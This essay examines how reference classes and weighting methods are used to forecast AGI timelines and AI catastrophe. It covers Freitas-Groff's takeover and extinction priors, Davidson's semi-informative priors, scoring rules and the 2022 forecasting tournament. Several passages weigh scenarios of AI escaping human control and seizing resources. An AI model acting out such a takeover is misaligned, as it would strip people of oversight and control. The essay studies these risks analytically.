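The critic also argued that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to GDP, so deductions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable. But this uncertainty also weakens forecasts based on history, because nobody can be sure which causes of electricity's slow spread will apply to AI. The historical record also offers little evidence on some questions, such as whether AI will automate all mental work. Telephones and television didn't, but they couldn't attempt most of it.

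The best reply to the critic is to name in advance observations that would count against the exemption. Yudkowsky did some of this in 2008. He defined a "fast" rise in capability as one lasting weeks or hours instead of years or decades. He predicted that an AI would not improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop, and that programmers would not be able to push an AI smoothly past the human level without setting off an intelligence explosion. If they got one smoothly as far as average human ability, he would count that as some evidence against his view. In 2013 he asked everyone in the dispute to state formally which models of growth they thought history had already ruled out.

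So his version of the claim could be proved wrong, though in most of these ways only after AI had reached or passed human ability. Forecasts about direction are also hard to score. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tried to judge whose predictions had done better, but a commenter on the post suspected that it interpreted Hanson's predictions in ways he wouldn't have accepted.

Hanson at least estimated the chance that his own reference class would fail. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the sequence of growth jumps didn't continue, Hanson gave that a probability between a quarter and a half.

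## The case for weighting many classes together

A forecaster who doubts a reference class as much as Hanson doubted his own has little reason to rely on it alone. The forecaster can instead use several classes and publish the weight given to each, so that readers can dispute the weights. Two studies have tried this for advanced AI, one to estimate the chance of a catastrophe and the other to estimate when it will be developed.

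### Six classes for an AI catastrophe

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) assembled six reference classes for the arrival of a superhuman AGI, an artificial general intelligence more capable than people. He wanted priors for human extinction and for the share of humanity's resources that the AI would come to control. Five of the classes bear on extinction. These are his estimates for the first fifty years.

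| Reference class | What he measured | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | share of other species they drove extinct | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | extinctions so far (none) | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Consumer products | share with a serious defect | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| AI systems to date | reported deaths, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.072% | 0.139% |
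| Other extinction threats | calculated risks from asteroids, biological attacks and so on | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| All classes, weighted | | 3.75% | 0.032% |

His priors for extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the classes. His priors for AI control of human resources were much higher, at 5% to 60%. The sixth class, governments and corporations, bears only on control. He treats them as the closest existing thing to superhuman agents and measures how much of the economy they run.

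The species class has the most weight in the overall average, and its figures required the most judgement. Half of all megafauna species (the largest animals) died out shortly after humans reached them. But humans are only one clever species, and to Freitas-Groff's knowledge no other ape has driven anything extinct. He therefore also divides the 50% by the eight living species of great ape, which gives 6.25%, and by 450 species of primate, which gives 0.11%. Of the 17 estimates in the class, 14 are versions of four figures about humans. The other three concern invasive mammals, such as predators that people introduced to islands with many birds.

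He then had to decide how fast an AI would act. If it moved at the pace of a biological species, almost nothing would happen in fifty years. If computation set the pace, it could do everything humans have done in that time. He gave each assumption half the weight, which cuts the species estimate for resources from 12% to 6%.

The remaining classes are less directly related to the question. The estimates of the risk that an asteroid or a supernova ends humanity rely on physics and on assumptions about how the size of disasters varies, because no such event has been observed. The product estimates range from the 58.5% of car models that face a recall within fifty years to a chance of about 1 in 5 billion of dying from recalled meat. For AI systems, he fitted curves to the deaths in a database of incidents and extended them to 8 billion deaths, but he warns that none of the curves passed a test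 of fit.

### Two ways to average

The overall figures of 3.75% and 0.032% come from the same classes. An arithmetic mean multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results. Freitas-Groff's geometric mean works on odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). It raises each estimate's odds to the power of its weight and multiplies them:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₖ^wₖ

Three of his species estimates are 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%. With equal weights, their arithmetic mean is 18.8%. The corresponding odds are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011, and their geometric mean is 0.042, which is a probability of 4.0%. If the smallest estimate were ten times smaller, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the probability from the geometric mean would fall to 1.9%. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, while very low ones strongly affect the geometric mean.

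The choice of rule changes the estimate for the whole species class by a factor of 13. The study's detailed section on species gives 8.24% and 0.907%, while its summary gives 6.69% and 0.524%, but that discrepancy is much smaller than the gap between the rules. The rule also changes which class looks most alarming. Newly capable species rank first by the arithmetic mean, but by the geometric mean the estimate from earlier inventions is five times as high as theirs.

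A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are, and a value near zero can dominate it. One extinction threat on the list, the collapse of the vacuum of space, has a chance of 10⁻⁶⁶⁰ a year. If the sixteen yearly risks in that table had equal weights, this entry alone would lower their geometric mean to about 10⁻⁴⁸. To avoid this, Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next most extreme value. The class of AI systems to date has a higher geometric mean than arithmetic mean because nine of its twelve yearly extrapolations gave zero, and only the geometric mean replaces them.

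The right rule depends on what the weights mean. If a weight is the probability that the new case will behave like members of a class, as in the two-class formula, the arithmetic mean is correct. Someone who sees one chance in three that AI will do to humans what humans did to megafauna can't consistently put the risk of extinction below about 17%. The geometric mean makes more sense when the estimates are several rough attempts to measure the same quantity, each of which may be wrong by some multiple. It is also convenient because if new evidence multiplies the odds in every estimate by five, the pooled odds also rise fivefold.

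Freitas-Groff reports both averages, 6.69% and 0.524%, which is fairer than choosing one. A forecaster who chose between them after seeing both would have as much freedom as one who chose between classes.

### How many inventions looked threatening

The class of earlier inventions has no extinctions to count, so its estimate has to start from a prior. Freitas-Groff uses a Beta prior, a curve that describes how plausible the forecaster finds each possible rate. Two numbers, a and b, fix its shape, and they act like imaginary cases seen in advance, a of them with the outcome and b without. After s occurrences in n real cases, the estimated rate is

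(a + s) / (a + b + n)

He sets a and b to 0.5, a standard choice for someone who knows very little. No invention has wiped out humanity, so s is 0 and the estimate is 0.5/(n + 1). This is Carnap's formula with λ equal to 1.

A forecaster who counts seven earlier inventions as threatening would give the next one a 6.25% chance of causing extinction, while one who counts 81 would give it a 0.61% chance. The history is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what each forecaster counts as a threatening invention.

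Freitas-Groff counted in three ways. First, he picked out every invention on a Wikipedia timeline for which he could construct a story ending in something like extinction. Second, he grouped these inventions into distinct categories. Third, he used the share of today's emerging technologies with plausible claims of extinction risk to estimate how many past technologies would have worried him. Working backwards from his fifty-year rates gives the counts.

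| What he counted | Implied n | Estimated chance of extinction | Rate that would leave a 1% chance of no extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual inventions | 81 | 0.61% | 5.5% |
| Categories of invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Number estimated from emerging technologies | about 6.9 | 6.33% | 49% |

The last column instead gives the highest true rate at which such a clean record would still have a 1% chance of occurring, calculated as 1 − 0.01^(1/n). A clean record across nine categories doesn't rule out a true rate of 39%.

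Grouping inventions into categories therefore raises the estimate about eightfold. Either count is defensible, since the hydrogen bomb can be seen as a new invention or as a bigger atomic bomb. Whoever compiles the list also knows that none of these inventions ended the world, and may struggle to judge how threatening they looked at the time. No surviving historian could list an invention that caused human extinction, so finding none is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Freitas-Groff raises this worry about natural disasters.

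The prior also has a large effect on the estimates. When n is 0, the formula gives 50%, which means that the first threatening invention had an even chance of killing everyone. Freitas-Groff accepts that this makes the estimates too high and suggests treating them as something like an upper bound.

### Davidson's trials

Davidson (2021) had earlier tried to replace that fifty-fifty start with something more realistic. His report, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, was written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on risks from AI. He wanted to estimate when someone would build AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and who heard once a year how much research people had done and that nobody had yet succeeded.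 He then asked what that person should have expected in 2021.

As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors*, a guide to the report, explains, the model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance that the forecaster gives to the first trial before seeing any results. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

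1 / (n + 1/f)

The chance of at least one success in the next m trials works out as m / (n + m + 1/f − 1).

If f is 1/2, the 64 years of failure up to 2020 leave a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But the same assumption implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years. Davidson thought this absurd for such an ambitious project, so he used four reference classes to find a lower f.

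| Reference class | What it suggests about f | His view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 for an optimist | most informative |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | weakly informative |
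| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

The class with the best data, mathematical conjectures, has the least influence on Davidson's estimate. Researchers had measured how long conjectures stay unsolved, but he doubted that proving one was much like building AGI. For the class he trusted most, he listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years, and he acknowledged that the list leaves out failures. He combined the four classes informally and chose a central value of 1/300, with a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. The central value gives a 4.2% chance (16/379) of AGI by 2036, and the range gives 1.5% to 8.9%.

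Past failures change the rule's estimate much less when f is small. They soon outweigh the prior when f is 1/2, but when f is 1/300, 64 failures only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364. The same would apply to the extinction estimates. If the first threatening invention had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity, Davidson's rule would give the next one a chance of about 0.099% after seven harmless cases and 0.093% after 81. The estimate would depend almost entirely on f and hardly at all on the disputed count.

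Davidson also tried counting trials by researchers' working time and by the computing power used to develop AI, both of which were growing quickly. With his central values, counting by researchers' time raised the estimate from 4% to 8%, and counting by computing power raised it to 15%. For his final central estimate, he gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. The result was about 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18%.

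The reviewers Davidson thanked for the full report included Hájek, who had argued that there is no single right class, and Hanson. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, and Davidson agreed that his figures depended on subjective choices of class. He also objected that the model ignores how close existing systems are to AGI, assumes that the chance of success never changes, and might give much the same answer if the definition of AGI were slightly easier or harder to meet.

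A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum copy of the guide, went further. They accepted a series of trials as a rough model but thought it made no sense to pick out a clear-cut "first trial", let alone to give it a probability that affects all the later ones. This is a fair complaint about the name, but f can also be interpreted as a guess about how long the project will take. It implies an even chance of success within the first 1/f − 1 years, so setting f at 1/300 amounts to guessing a median length of 299 years. People can argue about that guess without agreeing on when the first trial took place. The starting date also matters little when f is this low, since moving it from 1956 to 2000 changes the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%.

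Five full years have passed since Davidson's cut-off at the end of 2020. If no system met his definition in that time, there had been 69 failures by the end of 2025, and the calendar-year version with f at 1/300 gives 11/379, or 2.9%, for AGI by 2036. The estimate falls mainly because fewer years remain. During those five years, chatbots came into wide use and language models overtook the median member of the public at forecasting, but the rule still counts each year as a failure. In 2021 Davidson warned that the rule's near-term forecasts were too high because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. That reason for lowering them is much weaker now, and he always meant the figure as a prior for people to update with evidence of this kind.

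### Partial pooling

Freitas-Groff and Davidson weighted their classes by judgement. When the classes have records of their own, statisticians can let the data set part of the weight. Partial pooling moves each class's rate towards a common rate, and moves small classes furthest. One simple version is

estimate = (failures + k × common rate) / (cases + k)

Here k acts like a number of extra cases added to the class, which failed at the common rate. In the invented record of 40 technologies, 3 of the 5 autonomous ones failed, and the rate for all 40 was 20%. If k is 10, the estimate for a new autonomous technology is (3 + 2)/15, or 33%. With 60 failures in 100 autonomous technologies, the estimate would be 56%, because 10 extra cases have less effect on a larger class.

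Partial pooling removes the sudden jumps that came from rules for picking a single class. When the historian reclassified one autonomous failure as a success, model selection cut the estimate from 60% to 17.5%. With partial pooling and the same k, the estimate fell from 33% to 25%.

A forecaster can estimate k from how much the true rates differ between classes. If they differ widely, the common rate is a poor guide to any one class, so k should be small. The figures below assume a common rate of 20%.

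| Typical spread of true rates between classes | k | Estimate for autonomous technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 63 | 23% |
| 12 percentage points | 10 | 33% |
| 20 percentage points | 3 | 45% |

Estimating how much rates vary between classes requires many classes, each with enough cases to estimate its own rate. Data on hospitals and schools often meet this requirement. The classes that people propose for AI don't, since several have no occurrences, and it is hard to say what common rate extinct megafauna, recalled cars and supernovae could share. If a forecaster pools only technologies, the common rate will be a technology rate, so the forecaster still has to choose a reference class when deciding which classes to pool.

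Davidson's rule has the same form, with f as the common rate and k equal to 1/f. He considered varying k separately, and noted that it should be larger when AGI clearly belongs to one class whose members are all about equally difficult. He had no data on that, so he compared the effects of different values. With one value, 50 years of failure would cut a yearly chance of 1/100 to 1/600, which he found too large a drop, and with another only to 1/105, which he found too small. He chose a value in between that gave 1/150.

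### Reference class tennis with the scores visible

Commenters under *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* proposed different reference classes for meeting aliens. One thought the obvious guide was earlier cases of contact. Another asked why it wasn't the trend towards more peaceful contact as technology advances, which would predict extremely peaceful aliens. Someone pointed out that most stars don't seem to have been consumed, so perhaps any aliens within radio range are environmentalists. One participant suspected that in such cases people "perform a selective search for a reference class that supports a foregone conclusion".

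Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of estimates suggests a reasonable range. He also thinks it useful to see which class a high or low estimate depends on. In his study, only the megafauna that humans wiped out give an extinction risk well into double digits. Someone who puts the risk at 50% based on precedent is therefore relying on that case, and has to explain why the other apes don't count. An estimate of 1 in 10,000 requires an explanation of why AI should resemble an asteroid more than a rival species.

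Weighing several precedents together can turn a disagreement over which one applies into a question that people can investigate. Humans wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff compares the sudden arrivals to the worry that AI will become powerful very quickly. If he is right, two people who disagree about which continents are the better precedent can argue about how suddenly AI will arrive.

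His claim that the spread indicates a reasonable range is weaker. The estimates are the ones he thought of and could find data for, not a random sample, and he concludes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large". If he had added twenty kinds of natural disaster, most of the estimates would have been tiny. He gives less weight to estimates that largely repeat one another, but deciding which ones do is another judgement.

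### Weights that come from intuition

Publishing the weights doesn't stop a forecaster from choosing them to suit an opinion, and having more classes makes this easier. With five classes, a forecaster can adjust four weights to match a single opinion, and if that opinion lies anywhere between the lowest and highest rates, they can usually find a set of weights that looks balanced.

Davidson acknowledges doing something like this. He sometimes used his sense of a reasonable chance of AGI by a given year to constrain the inputs, adjusting each until they fitted together. This can catch mistakes, as when he rejected an f of 1/2 because of what it implied about the 1950s. But to the extent that a view about 2036 shaped f, the forecast for 2036 can't support that view. Double counting is also a risk, because anyone choosing f in 2021 already knew that 64 years of research had not produced AGI.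 If that knowledge made a low f seem natural, the failures lowered the forecast twice, once through f and again through n.

He let evidence change some of his weights. He gave each version of the model an intuitive starting weight, then raised or lowered it according to how well that version had predicted the lack of AGI by 2020. Suppose two versions start with equal weights, one with f at 1/2 and the other at 1/300. The first gives 64 straight failures a probability of 1/65 and the second gives them 82%, so the first's weight drops from 50% to about 2%. This is a proper use of a record, because the forecaster can't choose the result. However, an f of 1/1000 gives the same failures a probability of 94%, so the evidence favours it over 1/300 by a ratio of only 1.14. The record can rule out an absurd version, but the relative weights of two plausible ones still depend mostly on intuition.

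Using one set of weights for several questions limits how freely a forecaster can adjust them. A forecaster who sets them to get a 2% chance of extinction must then accept whatever they imply about other outcomes. Freitas-Groff says he was surprised by how far the priors for AI control exceeded those for extinction, which suggests he had not chosen his inputs to produce that gap. The meaning of the gap is less clear, because some of the measures of control are very loose. One treats the share of people who are citizens of a state, 99.9%, as a share of resources that governments control.

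## The case that no class is close enough

Taking a weighted average of reference classes makes sense only if at least one of them deserves some weight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no class of past events is close enough to human extinction from AI to give a probability, that no theory can supply one instead, and that governments should not base costly policies on the guesses that remain.

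They object to basing public policy on extinction forecasts, but not to academics or companies making them. Someone who quotes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to justify them, but a government that restricts people's freedom has to explain why to those it harms, such as companies that rely on openly released AI models. It can't do that if the forecaster can't explain the forecast.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

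Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". They describe a spectrum with coin tosses at one end and car accidents further along. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past data it uses, but that is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are further along than car accidents, and extinction from AI is well beyond political events.

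As a political example, they quote Philip Tetlock on Grexit, the possibility that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left by 2015, so the event looked unique. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could also see it as a negotiation failure, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. His wording defines these classes by their outcomes, but a forecaster can easily restate them as measurable frequencies, such as how often debt negotiations fail or how often states quit agreements they have signed.

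Proposed reference classes for human extinction from AI include animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI and whether anyone will lose control of it. They are right about control, but the rest of their claim is too broad. Davidson's trials bear on whether anyone will build AGI, and the extinction of the megafauna bears on what might follow if people lost control. A reader of their essay suggested another class that bears on what might follow, encounters such as those between the Spanish and the Aztecs, but noted that it would apply only once AI was both smarter than people and separate from them.

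No proposed class covers the middle step, losing control of a superintelligent system, because nobody has built one yet. If extinction requires all three steps, the classes for the other two can still put an upper limit on the risk. If, for illustration, the chance of building such a system were 50% and the chance of extinction after a loss of control were 20%, the overall risk could be anywhere from almost zero to 10%, and the classes couldn't narrow that range.

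A good theory can replace a missing reference class. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts his chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroid impacts are a real example. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor think this works only because the system is purely physical. The nearest equivalent for AI assumes that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a brain. That premise is far shakier, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such a system.

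Without a close enough reference class, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, high estimates from AI experts and low ones from superforecasters differed at least a hundredfold. Scott Alexander defended such numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, arguing that a percentage is just a clearer way to state an opinion than "fairly unlikely". He starts from a low prior because most technologies don't destroy the world, then raises it because AI seems more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that one-off events can have probabilities, but they object that stating an opinion clearly doesn't make it more than an opinion. Alexander's defence doesn't really answer this objection, since he accepts that a number needn't show how much evidence supports it.

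In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied that numbers also help people reason. She imagined someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times the stated figure. The mistake supports her case, since nobody could have caught it if she had written "remote" and "worrying", but consistent figures can still be wildly wrong.

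### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain a number. Nobody, they say, would believe a successful election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. They add that even if skill did carry over from one subject to another, the usual accuracy scores could hardly reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks.

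The Brier score, in the simple form used here, is the squared error from the hospital example, and lower is better. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and closer to zero is better. An 80% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.04 and a logarithmic score of −0.22 if the event happens, and 0.64 and −1.61 if it doesn't. Under both rules, forecasters expect to score best by reporting the probability they believe.

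In the thought experiment, forecasters F and G predict separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know each event's true probability. F always reports it, and so does G, except that G never reports less than 1%. They would receive the following scores for an event with a true probability of 0.1%.

| Result | F, logarithmic | G, logarithmic | F, Brier | G, Brier |
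|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | −0.001 | −0.010 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| It happens | −6.91 | −4.61 | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Average over many such events | −0.0079 | −0.0146 | 0.00100 | 0.00108 |

G overstates the risk tenfold, but on average this barely worsens its score. When the rare event does occur, G scores better than F. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so across all events F's average lead shrinks to about 0.000025 on the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 on the Brier score. By comparison, chance changes the score on a typical event by a few tenths.

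Averaging over N events reduces the effect of luck in proportion to 1/√N. If G's floor is ε, F's lead is roughly proportional to ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score. The number of forecasts needed to tell them apart is therefore on the order of

N ≈ 1/ε⁴ (logarithmic) and N ≈ 1/ε⁶ (Brier)

With a floor of 0.01, F needs about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. (These are rough magnitudes. Keeping the constants that the formulas drop raises the first to about two billion.)

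Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable", but whether it is depends heavily on how the test is set up. Much of the luck comes from F and G answering different questions. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical on every event above 1%, so most of the luck cancels out.

| Test | Forecasts needed, logarithmic | Forecasts needed, Brier |
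|---|---|---|
| Separate events, all probabilities | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same events, all probabilities | about 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| Same events, only those below 1% | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |

A thousand questions about rare events is a lot, but a forecasting site could run that many. The forecasters Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind also disagree by much more than F and G do, since one puts extinction at 1% and the other at one in a million. If both gave those figures for 300 independent events and none happened, the likelihood ratio would be about 20 in favour of the lower figure. But such a test would measure skill at forecasting events like floods and coups. As with the superforecasters' record on AI test scores, that skill may not carry over to extinction from AI.

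The scores penalize the opposite mistake very differently. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster will report the upper end of a range. Someone torn equally between 1% and one in a million does best by reporting the mean, about 0.5%, which is close to the top. But this may not be a distortion, because 0.5% is also the correct probability to act on if the two figures are rival hypotheses with equal chances of being right.

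Narayanan and Kapoor make a better case that forecasters are a biased group. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, partly because they find those reasons less persuasive and partly because they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. Looking for errors in only one direction is a poor way to estimate a risk, though that burden of proof may be a fair rule for policy.

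### When doing nothing is one of the options

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss a possible disaster. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he argues that the worse the disaster would be, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI doomsday, but his argument also applies to the later essay.

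Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. They had no large statistical trials to support the warning. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at around 1 in 100. Someone still had to decide whether to launch. Price argues that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever "doing nothing" is just one of the options. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks this case differs from AI only in degree, but he draws the opposite conclusion.

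A government that declines to state a probability may still act on one. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $100 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that the government values at $1,000 trillion. The restriction is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%:

$100 billion / (0.1 × $1,000 trillion) = 0.001

If a government accepts these invented figures but refuses the restriction because nobody knows the risk, it is acting as though the risk were below 0.1%. It could refuse for other reasons, such as a principle against restricting people on disputed evidence. But then it should say that the principle outweighs the risk, which is different from saying that the risk is unknown.

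The two sides disagree about which error to fear more. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is so dangerous, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price wants governments to treat AI risk the way an emergency room treats a possible heart attack, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat a restriction on AI more like a conviction. The lack of a reference class doesn't justify either burden of proof.

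Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any policy. Price agrees that this is a reasonable concern in general but says it isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. This is his weakest reply, since it relies on the estimates whose basis is in dispute.

Policymakers can avoid stating a probability by choosing policies that would help whatever the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this, and their examples in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) include helping hospitals and power grids find security flaws, and screening orders for synthetic biology materials. These measures would be useful against human attackers even if AI added no danger. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, which also rejects extinction probabilities, points out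 that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a headline probability for the next pandemic. The two cases are only partly comparable, because pandemics have happened many times. Money spent on hospitals is also not available for research on controlling AI, so anyone ranking the two still needs some idea of how likely each danger is.

The 2024 essay goes further than recommending safe choices. It claims that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asks by how much, and another reader asks how the authors can know even the direction if the risk is so hard to estimate. They could answer that a causal argument can show a direction without a number, for instance that restrictions deprive defenders of tools that determined attackers will get anyway. But people who expect AI to escape human control also argue from causes, and Narayanan and Kapoor would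 have to judge both arguments by the same standard. (Hickman is less fair in treating their word "negligible" as a forecast. They wrote only that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible.)

### Forecasting the economy but not extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor denied that extinction from AI has a reference class, but a year later they used one to forecast AI's economic effects. They wrote that electricity, computers and the internet each took several decades to spread through the economy, and that "we should expect the same to happen with AI". A critic could suspect them of accepting precedents only when they are reassuring.

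Their best defence is that the two outcomes differ in how many comparable cases exist. Several general-purpose technologies have spread through modern economies, and historians can measure how long each one took. No technology has caused human extinction. If comparability is a matter of degree, it is consistent to accept one class and reject another whose cases are much less comparable. The 2024 essay had already allowed for this by endorsing forecasts of economic effects, on the grounds that these are not unique or rare events. People can also check such forecasts over time, and mistakes in them do less harm.

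The defence is sound, though it rests on the difference between having only about three past cases and having none. Three cases can suggest that change will take decades, but they can't support a precise probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't offer one. In 2024 they likewise accepted "qualitative insights" from past breakthroughs and catastrophes but rejected numerical estimates.

They also try not to apply the economic precedent where it doesn't fit. In their 2026 Knight Institute essay, they explain that slow adoption by firms doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Someone can therefore accept their economic forecast and reject their view of the risks, as Derek Thompson does.

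Narayanan and Kapoor are less careful about misalignment. They argue that an AI system which took its instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and they call this a fundamental feature of how organisations adopt technology. Here they do use the record of earlier technologies to support a view about catastrophe, specifically about whether building a powerful system would lead to losing control of it. They can fairly call this a qualitative lesson. But if precedents can count as qualitative lessons, so can the fate of the chimpanzees, and the lack of a numerical base rate is no reason to consider only one of them.

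## What evidence could decide between categories

People who compare AI with electricity and people who compare it with a new species disagree about which features make cases comparable. Narayanan and Kapoor look at how workplaces adopt a technology, while their critics look at what it can do. The two sides also disagree about whether people who forecast elections and wars well can forecast AI well.

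Each category leads to some predictions that the others don't share. Someone who compares AI to electricity should expect firms to adopt it slowly even while its test scores rise quickly. Someone who relies on the species comparison should expect AI agents to become harder to control as they become more capable. If AI belongs with Hanson's growth jumps, growth should speed up sharply across the whole economy. But everyone in the dispute expects AI to keep improving, so a new record on a mathematics test has a likelihood ratio close to 1 unless one side had called it unlikely. Forecasting tournaments help because participants write down their probabilities before anyone knows the outcome.

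### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams over four stages, and the organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers also paid people for predicting what other participants would say.

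*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. It also reports that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. This suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is, which choosing a class of technologies would not settle.

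The figures may depend heavily on the format of the question. In a separate survey, members of the public gave answers six orders of magnitude lower when asked about extinction in odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities, but nobody had measured it. The experts also may not have been typical. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the lack of persuasion on these departures, team loyalties and the difficulty of arguing through written comments.

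Some teams argued openly about reference classes. Hadshar, who summarised their reasoning about when advanced AI would arrive, quotes a team whose members split between recent trends and "the long view". Those with short timelines extrapolated from the language models of the previous year or two, while the others pointed to about 75 years of failed optimistic predictions about AI. Both records were real, and the choice between them could move a forecast by decades.

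By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
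| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four, so together they are much weaker evidence than four independent results would be, and perhaps little stronger than one.

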